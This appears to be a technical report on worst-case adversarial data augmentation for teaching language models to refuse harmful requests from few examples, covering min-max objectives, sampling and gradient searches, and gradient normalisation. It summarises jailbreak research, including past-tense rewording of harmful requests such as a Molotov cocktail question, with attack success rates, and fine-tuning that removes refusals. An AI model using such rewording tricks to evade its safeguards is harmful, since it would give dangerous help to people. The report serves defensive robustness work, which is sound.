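# Worst-case adversarial data augmentation when only a few harmful examples are known

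## Why do a few known bad examples teach too little?

Data augmentation means adding changed copies of the training examples to a machine-learning model's training set. In worst-case adversarial data augmentation, the developer searches for the changed copy of each example on which the model currently does worst, and trains the model on that copy. These methods draw on robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up under the least favourable conditions, and on computer vision, where researchers used them to make image classifiers harder to fool. In work on language models, the purpose is usually safety. A developer wants the model to refuse every request for some kind of harm, but often has only a handful of examples of that harm.

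Suppose a developer has five requests from people committing bank fraud, all for an email that seems to come from a bank and tricks the reader into giving up a password. The developer pairs each request with a refusal and trains the model until it refuses all five. Then somebody asks how fraudsters worded such emails in the 2010s, and the model writes a complete one. The five requests are known bad examples, meaning labelled instances of the harm that the developer already has. The question about the 2010s is a variant, a changed version that should still count as the same harm because the answer is just as usable.

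### What average-loss training leaves open

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the developer wants. For refusals a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the refusal. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.05, the loss is about 3. The training loss is the average over the training examples:

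$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the refusal paired with it, and n is five. Average-loss training adjusts θ to make L small. In practice, developers add harmless requests with helpful answers, because training only on refusals does nothing to discourage a model from refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined loss as a sum over harmful requests, weighted by α, plus a sum over harmless ones, weighted by 1 − α.

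Generalisation is the extent to which good results on the training examples carry over to other examples. The formula doesn't guarantee good generalisation. A model could fit the five requests with the rule "refuse to help people deceive others for money" or with the rule "refuse when the prompt asks for an email and mentions a bank". The training loss is equally low under both rules, so the five examples don't favour the first rule, which is better. A model that followed the second rule would fail to refuse the historical question if it didn't mention a bank, and would refuse to help a customer write to her bank about a lost card.

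Experiments show both kinds of error. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied small classifiers that use a language model's hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token at its inner layers) to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. The classifiers were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same collections as the training data, but only between 0% and 43% of the time on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. The team then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled most of these prompts harmful. When the team reworded the same innocent prompts to break up the sentence pattern, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. This last result is persuasive because only the form of the prompts changed.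 Still, these were simple classifiers attached to a model, and the model's own refusals could rely on a better signal than sentence pattern.

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests while keeping the rest of the wording, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests only, it refused all of them, but it also refused 96% of rewrites that had drifted far from the original wording, so it may have been refusing nearly everything. The run with α = 0.2, which gave most of the weight to harmless data, is better evidence. That model refused 71% of the close rewrites and 45% of the distant ones, so it refused harmless requests more often when they resembled the training text.

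### The past-tense finding

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) made this weakness hard to ignore. The experiment used 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request as a question about the past, up to 20 times. For example, "How to make a Molotov cocktail?" became "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" The attack counted as successful if any rewrite of a request drew an unsafe answer, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which this happened. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe. The results for four of the models were as follows.

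| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 attempts | Future tense, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because it sets a direct request against the best of 20 rewrites. The GPT-4o figure also falls from 88% to 65% with a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B. But a single past-tense attempt succeeded on GPT-4o 57% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, so repetition accounts for only part of the gap.

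R2D2's developers had already trained it adversarially against an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, but that training did not cover a change of tense. The results by category also fit the idea that models had learned to refuse based on particular words. For most models, the attack succeeded almost every time on hacking and fraud, and less often on harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harassment and sexual content requests contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal whatever the tense.

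They also showed that adding past-tense requests to the training data closes the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, attack success fell from 74% to 24%, while over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, rose from 3% to 6% on a set of borderline questions. At 5%, attack success fell to zero but over-refusal rose to 22%, and at 30% over-refusal reached 61%. The model could therefore learn to refuse past-tense requests, but the fix depended on somebody having noticed the problem with the past tense first, which a developer with five examples of a new harm cannot count on.

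Those models are now old, so the 2024 percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. But the weakness has not gone away. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) still lists past-tense rewording and translation as simple changes that get past adversarially trained models, though its own experiments use fairly small open models. Rewording had mixed effects in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers seven models and harmful prompts translated into 60 languages. On the HarmBench test set, paraphrased prompt templates had a lower attack success rate than the main template for six of the seven models, but on another test set, WildGuard, paraphrasing raised the rate.

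An average over rewordings can hide failures, however. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares five wordings of the same harmful requests in five models. No single rewording made the models less safe on average. But different requests failed under different wordings, and the share of requests that failed under at least one wording was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share that failed under the worst single wording. Chance does not seem to explain this, because repeating 370 requests unchanged produced no new failures in the two models checked. Checking whether a model handles a given request safely therefore requires testing that request's own worst wording.

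Sometimes new harmful cases differ from the known examples in more than wording. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when the model controls a robot. This is an early result, since the samples were small and each task had only one wording. Still, paraphrasing chat examples would not have produced this form of harm.

### Why an average is a poor target for rare harms

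More examples would narrow these gaps, but a model can still perform very well on average and fail in the cases that matter. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the developer has to avoid the worst failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000. Its average performance is nearly perfect, but if it receives ten million requests a day, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Attackers do not pick their requests at random, so the number could be much higher.

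A catastrophe here means an event so bad that the developer is unwilling to let it happen even once. Suppose a model works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript and a reward. During training, the developer can ask an oracle, perhaps a human reviewer, whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic. The reviewer should count only transcripts where the model made a terrible decision in a situation it could plausibly meet. Once the model is in use, there is no time to ask, and a single catastrophic transcript means failure. Two numbers describe the model's performance: the probability of a catastrophe, and the reward it earns if none occurs. Average loss combines them. A rare disaster adds only its small probability multiplied by its loss, so slightly better answers to everyday questions can make up for it.

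With unlimited use of the oracle, the following procedure works in principle. Before each episode, the developer searches every possible situation for one in which the model would act catastrophically. If the search finds one, the developer adds it to the training data with a very low reward and searches again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections, but the search is impractical because the number of situations grows exponentially.

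In adversarial training, the developer searches for catastrophic behavior as far as resources allow, and hopes that if the search finds none, none will occur in the world. That is a lot to hope for, since the world is far more varied than any training run. The argument also assumes that the system can avoid catastrophe in every situation. This seems reasonable for a chatbot, because it can always decline to answer. Unless the reviewer judges the system's decisions as well as their results, the assumption is less clear for a system that acts in the world, where disaster may follow whatever it does.

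### Training on the worst variant

A developer with five examples cannot search every situation, but can search around the five. The remedy keeps the average over known bad examples and replaces the loss on each one with the highest loss on any of its variants:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in P(x_i)}\;\ell(x',y_i;\theta)$$

The perturbation set $P(x_i)$ contains all the variants of example $i$ that the method may choose from. The maximum is the worst-case loss for that example. Training alternates between finding the variant with the highest loss and updating the model to lower its loss on that variant. Hu and colleagues use an objective of this form, creating variants by slightly shifting the input vectors that represent the prompt's tokens.

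In an invented example, the model refuses one of the five fraud requests with probability 0.9 as originally written, 0.67 in translation and 0.05 in the past tense. The losses are about 0.1, 0.4 and 3. Ordinary training on the original uses only the loss of 0.1, which leaves little to correct. Averaging over the three forms gives a loss of about 1.2. The worst-case objective uses only the largest loss, 3, so the next update trains only on the past-tense form.

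There is evidence that a filter learns more from variants of a known attack than from repeated copies of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a filter to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, using one observed example of each of several attack strategies. When the team filled the training set with copies of the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. When they filled it with up to 1,000 generated imitations per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. The imitations kept the style of the attack and changed the harmful topic, which is nearly the reverse of the fraud case. The team did not search for the worst imitation, so the experiment supports adding variants but leaves open how much that search would add.

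Much depends on what the perturbation set contains. R2D2 was trained against bad variants, but these did not include changes of tense. If the set is too broad and includes the harmless filing-cabinet request as a variant of the burglary, the method will train the model to refuse it. Even with a sound set, preparing for the worst case can reduce ordinary performance, and Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, criticise adversarial training as overly conservative for this reason. The outer average also still runs over only five examples, and a thorough search around each of them does not supply a form of fraud unlike all of them.

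### Two different aims

Training on worst-case versions of harmful examples can mean either teaching a model to reject forms of a harm that were not in its training data, or protecting it against harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful data that removes the model's safety behaviour. An attacker who can change the weights, for instance because the developer has published them, can remove that behaviour without a clever prompt.

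An attacker may need very little data to try to weaken a model's refusals through fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses only 10 harmful examples to test how easily further training destabilises refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability that a model opens its answer with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across five models before harmful fine-tuning, and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. With a defence applied during training, it was between 0.34 and 0.77. A defender can also prepare for harmful changes to the model's weights. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a method that simulates the weight update an attacker would make and steers the model towards weights from which such an update achieves little.

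A model can achieve one aim without the other. For example, it could refuse every rewording of the five fraud requests and still stop refusing after brief training on harmful examples. This report focuses on rejecting unseen forms of a harm, and covers resistance to later training where the same techniques serve both aims.

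## How does training on the worst variant work?

The worst-case objective nests one problem inside another. The inner maximisation searches for the variant with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation updates the weights to reduce that loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applied this formulation to image classifiers and traced it back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on such problems in the 1930s and 1940s. A low worst-case loss means that the loss is low on every variant in the perturbation set, which guarantees that none of them can evade the model. The guarantee does not extend to variants outside the set, and it holds only if the search finds the highest loss.

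As in ordinary refusal training, harmless data has to keep the model from refusing everything. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse with images. When they trained small networks against a strong search, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. For a chatbot, the harmless requests and their helpful answers form the retain set, which adds a second term to the objective:

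$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in P(x_i)}\;\ell(x',y_i;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell(r_j,a_j;\theta)$$

Here $r_j$ is one of k harmless requests, $a_j$ is its helpful answer, and λ sets how much the harmless requests count.

### The algorithm

For the developer with five fraud requests, training goes as follows.

1. Draw a known bad example, such as a request for a fake bank email, together with its refusal.
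2. Define its perturbation set, for instance translations, changes of tense and changes of bank, all of which ask for an equally usable email.
3. Hold the weights fixed and search the set for the variant with the highest loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on that variant, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest.
5. Draw a harmless request from the retain set, compute the gradient of its loss, multiply it by λ and add it to the first gradient.
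6. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
7. Start again with another example, and stop when the worst-case loss no longer falls or the model begins to refuse too many harmless requests.

The search has to run again after every update because changing the weights can lower the loss on one variant and raise it on another.

Training can use the worst variant's gradient alone because it equals the gradient of the maximum loss, provided the list of variants is finite and no two tie for the highest loss. Under those conditions, a tiny change in the weights does not alter which variant is worst. Danskin's theorem extends this result to continuous sets if the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common neural network components violate the first of these two requirements and practical searches violate the second, but the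 worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

Some versions also train on the original example. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm in which each update lowers the sum of the loss on the original text and the loss on its perturbed version.

Most of the extra computation comes from the search. An ordinary update needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Trying m variants adds m forward passes. A search that takes K gradient steps adds K forward and K backward passes, so an update takes about eight times as much computation with seven steps and about 41 times as much with 40. The retain set adds one more forward and one more backward pass. These multiples matter less with only five known bad examples than they would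 with a large dataset, and writing and checking the text variants may well take longer than running the model on them.

### Which variants drive the update

Suppose one request has four variants, on which the model's losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.9. Ordinary augmentation lowers the mean loss, 0.625, so each variant's gradient has a weight of one quarter. Worst-case training lowers the maximum loss, 1.9, so it uses only the fourth variant's gradient, at full weight.

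The gradients also differ in size. If refusal is a single yes-or-no decision and p is the probability of refusing, the loss pushes the log-odds of refusal up with strength 1 − p. A variant that the model already refuses therefore produces only a small gradient.

| Loss on the variant | Probability of refusal | Push under ordinary augmentation | Push under worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |
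| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

With four variants, the failing one supplies about 61% of the total push even under ordinary augmentation, so ordinary augmentation and worst-case training move the model in fairly similar directions. The methods differ more when failures are rare. If 99 variants have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1.9, the mean is 0.118, which looks fine, and the failing variant supplies only about 8% of the push. Worst-case training would give it the whole push, provided the search found it. Some methods compromise between the two. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021), for example, computes a weight for each variant.

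### Searching by sampling

The simpler search draws m variants at random, measures the loss on each and keeps the one with the highest loss. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried this with m = 10 in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. At each step, one network trained on a single random variant of each image, and another trained on the worst of ten. The test applied 775 combinations of rotation and shift to every image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

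| Training | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst of 775 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| One random variant | 66.0% | 32.9% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 52.8% | 91.3% | 69.2% |

The jailbreak experiment by Peng and colleagues did not show how much searching for the worst variant helps beyond training on varied examples. For rotated and shifted images, the search helps considerably. The CIFAR-10 comparison is more reliable than the ImageNet one, because the ImageNet network trained on random variants also lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered photographs and may have been an unusually weak baseline. Training on the worst of ten variants took about six times as long as standard training.

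Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) used the same search in *MaxUp*, but mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary data rather than resistance to attack. MaxUp takes any existing augmentation method, draws m variants of each example from it, and updates the model on the one with the highest loss. When training a network from scratch, the team first made five passes through the data with ordinary augmentation. The table gives some of the results. The image rows show accuracy, and the two text rows show perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

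| Data and model | Source of variants | m | Without MaxUp | With MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Patches pasted in from other images | 4 | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, Fix-EfficientNet-B8 | Patches pasted in from other images | 4 | 85.57% | 85.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Masked squares | 4 | 94.84% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | Masked squares | 4 | 73.64% | 75.26% |
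| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | Masked squares | 10 | 81.59% | 82.48% |
| Penn Treebank, LSTM | Word vectors set to zero | 2 | 55.01 | 54.27 |
| WikiText-2, LSTM | Word vectors set to zero | 2 | 61.34 | 60.19 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The CIFAR figures are averages over five runs, and the 1.6-point gain for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, the team took fully trained networks and trained them briefly with MaxUp, so a gain of 0.3 points is harder to attribute to choosing the worst variant.

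Searching more variants did not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110's accuracy rose from 73.64% with one variant to 75.26% with four, then fell to 75.19% with ten and 74.37% with twenty. The larger WideResNet did best with ten. Gong and colleagues recommend more variants for larger models.

Another MaxUp experiment, closer to safety concerns, measured certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labeling correctly under any change up to a given size. The variants were images with added Gaussian noise, for which MaxUp also acts approximately as a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. For changes of size 0.25, MaxUp certified 74% of CIFAR-10 images, the same as an earlier method that used a gradient search, while ordinary noise augmentation certified 60%. For changes of size 2.75, MaxUp certified 15%, the earlier method 12%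 and ordinary noise augmentation 4%. At least with this kind of noise, training on the worst of several random draws worked as well as a much more elaborate search.

The conference version of *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds measured training times. Using four variants increased the time for one pass through the data from 36 to 58 seconds for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and from 3.6 to 5.2 hours for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Choosing the worst variant from low-resolution copies reduced the ImageNet time to 4.4 hours with no loss of accuracy. The paper also covers three-dimensional shapes represented as point clouds. On these, with noise as the augmentation, MaxUp raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.9% at the lowest level of detail but only from 92.0% to 92.3% at the highest.

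The models in these experiments are now old, and the setting is quite different from that of rare harms. ImageNet supplied about 1.3 million training images, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The experiments support the claim that training on the worst of several variants can generalise better than training on a random one. They did not test whether five examples are enough, or whether the benefit extends to a new form of harm.

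Sampling can also miss rare failures. If the model fails on 1% of the variants in the set, ten random draws include at least one of those variants only about 10% of the time. Drawing new variants at every update partly compensates, because later draws may include variants that earlier ones missed, but a very rare failure could still go unsampled throughout training.

### Searching with gradients

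Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so for images a developer can do better than draw at random. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. Projected gradient ascent follows that gradient in many small steps. Mądry and colleagues used this rule:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{P(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x^{t},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

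The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount η. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point in the set.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The search could move each pixel by at most 0.3 from its original value, and took 40 steps of 0.01. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and its gradient always points towards more brightness, it reaches 0.80 after 30 steps. The next step would take it to 0.81, so the projection puts it back at 0.80. In practice, each search started from a random point inside the limits, so the same image led to different searches during training.

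An ordinary network classified 99.2% of the unaltered digits correctly, but a single gradient step cut that to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and still scored 89.3% on the hardest test, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, a much harder dataset, the protection was substantial but far from complete. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under a 20-step search. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same kind of network reached after ordinary training.

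These searches have not been proven to find the worst variant. As a check, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each collection and ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The searches for a given image ended at different places but with very similar losses. This is good evidence that further gradient searches would not find a much higher loss, though it does not rule out an isolated point that has one.

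The same search did badly when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to rotations and shifts. A standard CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy against a 200-step gradient search, but only 20.1% against the worst of ten random draws and 2.8% against the full grid of 775 combinations. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search stops at whichever one is nearby. Which search works better therefore depends on the shape of the perturbation set, and taking many steps does not guarantee a thorough search.

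Gradients are also hard to use on text because there is no small step from one word to the next, as Altinisik and colleagues point out. Trying every combination of substitutions quickly becomes impossible, since a ten-word request with five possible substitutes for each word already has about 60 million versions. Developers can sample rewordings, or use methods such as greedy search that change a few important words at a time. They can also apply gradient steps to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, which can move by small amounts. The algorithm that Altinisik and colleagues describe starts with a random shift of the embeddings, then takes several gradient steps and clips the result to a fixed limit. The shifted vectors may not correspond to any text that a person could type.

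### Does every variant keep its label?

The objective pairs the same refusal, $y_i$, with every variant in $P(x_i)$, so the method assumes that every variant still deserves a refusal.

Image researchers ran into this problem early. Mądry and colleagues note that if a search may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly except by chance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made smaller changes that led human labellers to put an image in a different class, while adversarially trained networks kept their original answer. Some of those networks were provably robust to changes of that size, so they were guaranteed to misclassify these images. The team also found that defences against the usual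 attacks made networks less accurate on such images. The equivalent in a chatbot is a model that still refuses a request after it has been changed into a harmless one.

Labelling errors do more damage when training uses the worst variant than in ordinary augmentation. Suppose the fraud request with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.9 gains a fifth variant by mistake: "How can I recognise an email that only pretends to come from my bank?" A good model answers this question, so its probability of refusing might be 0.02, which gives a loss of about 3.9 on the refusal. Because this is the highest of the five losses, the whole harmful-example part of the update trains the model to refuse a customer who is trying to avoid fraud. Ordinary augmentation would give the mistake a weight of one fifth. The search will also keep selecting this variant until the model learns to refuse it or another variant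 has a higher loss.

The better the model already is at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the more reliably the search picks harmless variants mislabelled as harmful. A more thorough search makes this worse because it is more likely to find one. If 2% of the variants are harmless, ten random draws include at least one of them 18% of the time, and fifty draws 64% of the time. A more thorough search therefore helps only if few variants are mislabelled.

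A retain set offers some protection, because a similar harmless question in it would pull the model back towards answering. But the two losses conflict, and the outcome depends on λ and on how closely the retain set covers the questions where they do. Xue and colleagues' model still over-refused when most of the weight was on harmless data.

Another protection is to check the variants. In *TeachAugment* (2022), the augmentation must raise the loss of the model in training while keeping the loss of a second model, the teacher, low. An unrecognisable image sharply raises the teacher's loss, so the search avoids it. For text, a developer could have a judge model or a person confirm that each variant is still harmful before the search may choose it. But if the judge fails to recognise the same kinds of harm as the model, it will reject the harmful variants the developer most needs. Altinisik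 and colleagues also note that it is difficult to measure how far a changed text preserves the original's meaning.

### What if the model already handles every variant?

A very cautious perturbation set avoids harmless variants but may leave the model almost nothing to learn. If the developer allows only a change of bank name, the losses might be 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The worst variant then pushes the model with a strength of about 0.03, compared with 0.85 for the failing variant in the earlier example, so the update barely changes the model. The low worst-case loss looks like success even if the model still answers the same request in the past tense.

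A weak search can also make a model look more robust than it is, even with a larger set. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on variants made with a single large gradient step, the networks learned to handle that narrow range of images but had no resistance to the multi-step search.

Robustness to one set of perturbations also does not reliably carry over to another. Engstrom and colleagues took networks trained against small pixel changes and tested them on the grid of rotations and shifts. Accuracy was 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8% for the standard network, and 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. The past-tense attack showed the same limit in R2D2.

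Widening the set does not always help. When the same team trained with rotations of up to 40 degrees and larger shifts, but tested within the original limits, worst-case accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet. A developer can measure how wide a set of rotations is, but rewordings have no such scale, so somebody has to judge each kind of change separately. For example, they have to decide whether a request for a fraudulent email is still the same harm when it is rewritten as a question about history, a scene in a novel or a training exercise for bank staff.

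## What does gradient normalisation do?

Gradient normalisation divides the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by its length, which leaves only a direction for the search. The developer then sets the distance separately, because the gradient's length measures how steeply the loss rises and is a poor guide to how far the search should move. Pixels and embeddings, unlike rewordings, have a natural scale, so the developer can limit the search to changes of at most some length ε.

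### The worst small step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input x, and let δ be a change to that input. For small changes, the loss is nearly linear:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore largest when δ points along g and uses the whole allowance ε:

$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad \ell(x+\delta^{*})\approx\ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$$

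The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Many image experiments instead use the maximum norm, which lets every pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others. The loss then rises most when each pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. This worst step is ε·sign(g), and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. That is why a sign appears in the update rule that Mądry and colleagues used.

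Every such limit has a matching measure of the gradient, called the dual norm. It is the largest value that g·v can take when v has size at most one:

$$\lVert g\rVert_{*}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le 1} g\cdot v$$

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves that, to first order, the worst step of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The maximum norm and the sum of absolute values are duals of each other.

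### A worked example

Suppose a detector reads two numbers from each input and computes a score with weights (3, 4). A positive score means "harmful". For a harmful input, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The input (1, 0) has a score of 3, so the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the loss is 0.049. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.142, −0.190). Dividing it by its length, 0.237, gives the direction (−0.6, −0.8).

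A normalised step of 0.5 moves the input to (0.7, −0.4). The score falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. An unnormalised step multiplies the gradient itself by 0.5, so the input moves by only 0.119, less than a quarter of the allowance, and the loss reaches just 0.086. A developer who used the unnormalised search would conclude that the detector was nearly safe. The training update would also be weak, because it pushes the score up with a strength of 0.05 on the original input and 0.08 on the unnormalised variant, compared with 0.38 on the normalised one.

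The choice of norm matters as well. The table shows the worst step of size 0.5 under three limits.

| Limit on the change | Worst step | First-order estimate of the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | (0, −0.5) | 0.143 | 0.313 |
| Euclidean length | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.167 | 0.474 |
| Largest single change | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.215 | 0.974 |

A developer may not know which norm will limit an attacker's changes. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, built a search that tries the worst step under each of the three norms at every iteration and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way was 47.0% accurate when the attacker could use any of the three, versus 40.6% for earlier approaches.

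All the first-order estimates in the table are far too low because they assume the loss keeps rising at its initial rate, whereas the slope steepens as the detector becomes less certain. Over the Euclidean step, the gradient's length grows from 0.237 to 1.89. Adding the curvature at the starting point, as *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) does for a classifier of this kind, raises the estimate from 0.167 to 0.308, still well below the true value of 0.474.

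The steps themselves are exactly right in this case, because the gradient of a linear detector points the same way everywhere. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use this property to write the worst-case loss under the maximum norm without any search. The same reasoning for Euclidean length gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)=\ln\!\left(1+e^{-w\cdot x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

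With w = (3, 4), the exponent is −3 + 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, and the loss is again 0.474.

In a neural network, the gradient's direction usually changes as the input moves. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that, where the loss is locally convex, the best Euclidean perturbation follows the normalised gradient at the perturbed point, which isn't known in advance. One way to find it is to take a step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and step again from the original input in the new direction. Repeating this converges if the curvature times 2ε is smaller than the gradient's length at the original input. For a small enough ε, the first step is already close to the final perturbation.

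### Why well-fitted examples need normalisation

For the detector, the gradient's length is (1 − p) times the length of the weight vector, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct label. As training pushes p towards 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so an unnormalised search hardly moves. Maini and colleagues give the same reason for normalising steps, noting that gradients at the training examples are usually too small for efficient progress.

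The gradient can be small even when the worst variant is nearby. Multiplying the detector's weights by ten, to (30, 40), changes none of its decisions, and the input still has to move 0.6 before the label changes. But the score is now 30, and the gradient's length has dropped to about 5 × 10⁻¹². An unnormalised step would barely move the input, while a normalised step of 0.5 still reaches (0.7, −0.4).

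Normalisation fails, however, if the computer rounds such a tiny gradient to zero, because zero has no direction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so a 100-step search achieved little. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made the search much more effective without changing the network's decisions. They then combined several attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. For 13 of them, it lowered the measured robustness by more than 10%.

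The gradient can also be zero without any rounding. Ma and colleagues describe a linear regression with many inputs, where only the first varies in the data. Gradient descent learns the first weight perfectly but leaves the others at their random starting values, because their inputs never vary. The loss and its gradient are zero on all the data, yet small changes to those other inputs can cause a large error. A developer with five examples is probably in a similar position, because five requests cover very few of the directions in which an embedding can move. Starting the search from a random nearby point helps, since the gradient there is usually nonzero.

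Normalisation moves every example the same distance, but the loss still rises by different amounts. To first order, the loss rises by ε‖g‖, so the same step raises it less for a well-fitted example, whose gradient is usually shorter. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) builds on a lemma that a lower loss always goes with a shorter gradient. This is true for the linear detector, but it is better read as a tendency in a neural network, because the steepness of the score also varies between inputs.

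### Worst-case training as a gradient penalty

Substituting the first-order rise into the worst-case objective removes the inner maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\rVert_{*}\Big]$$

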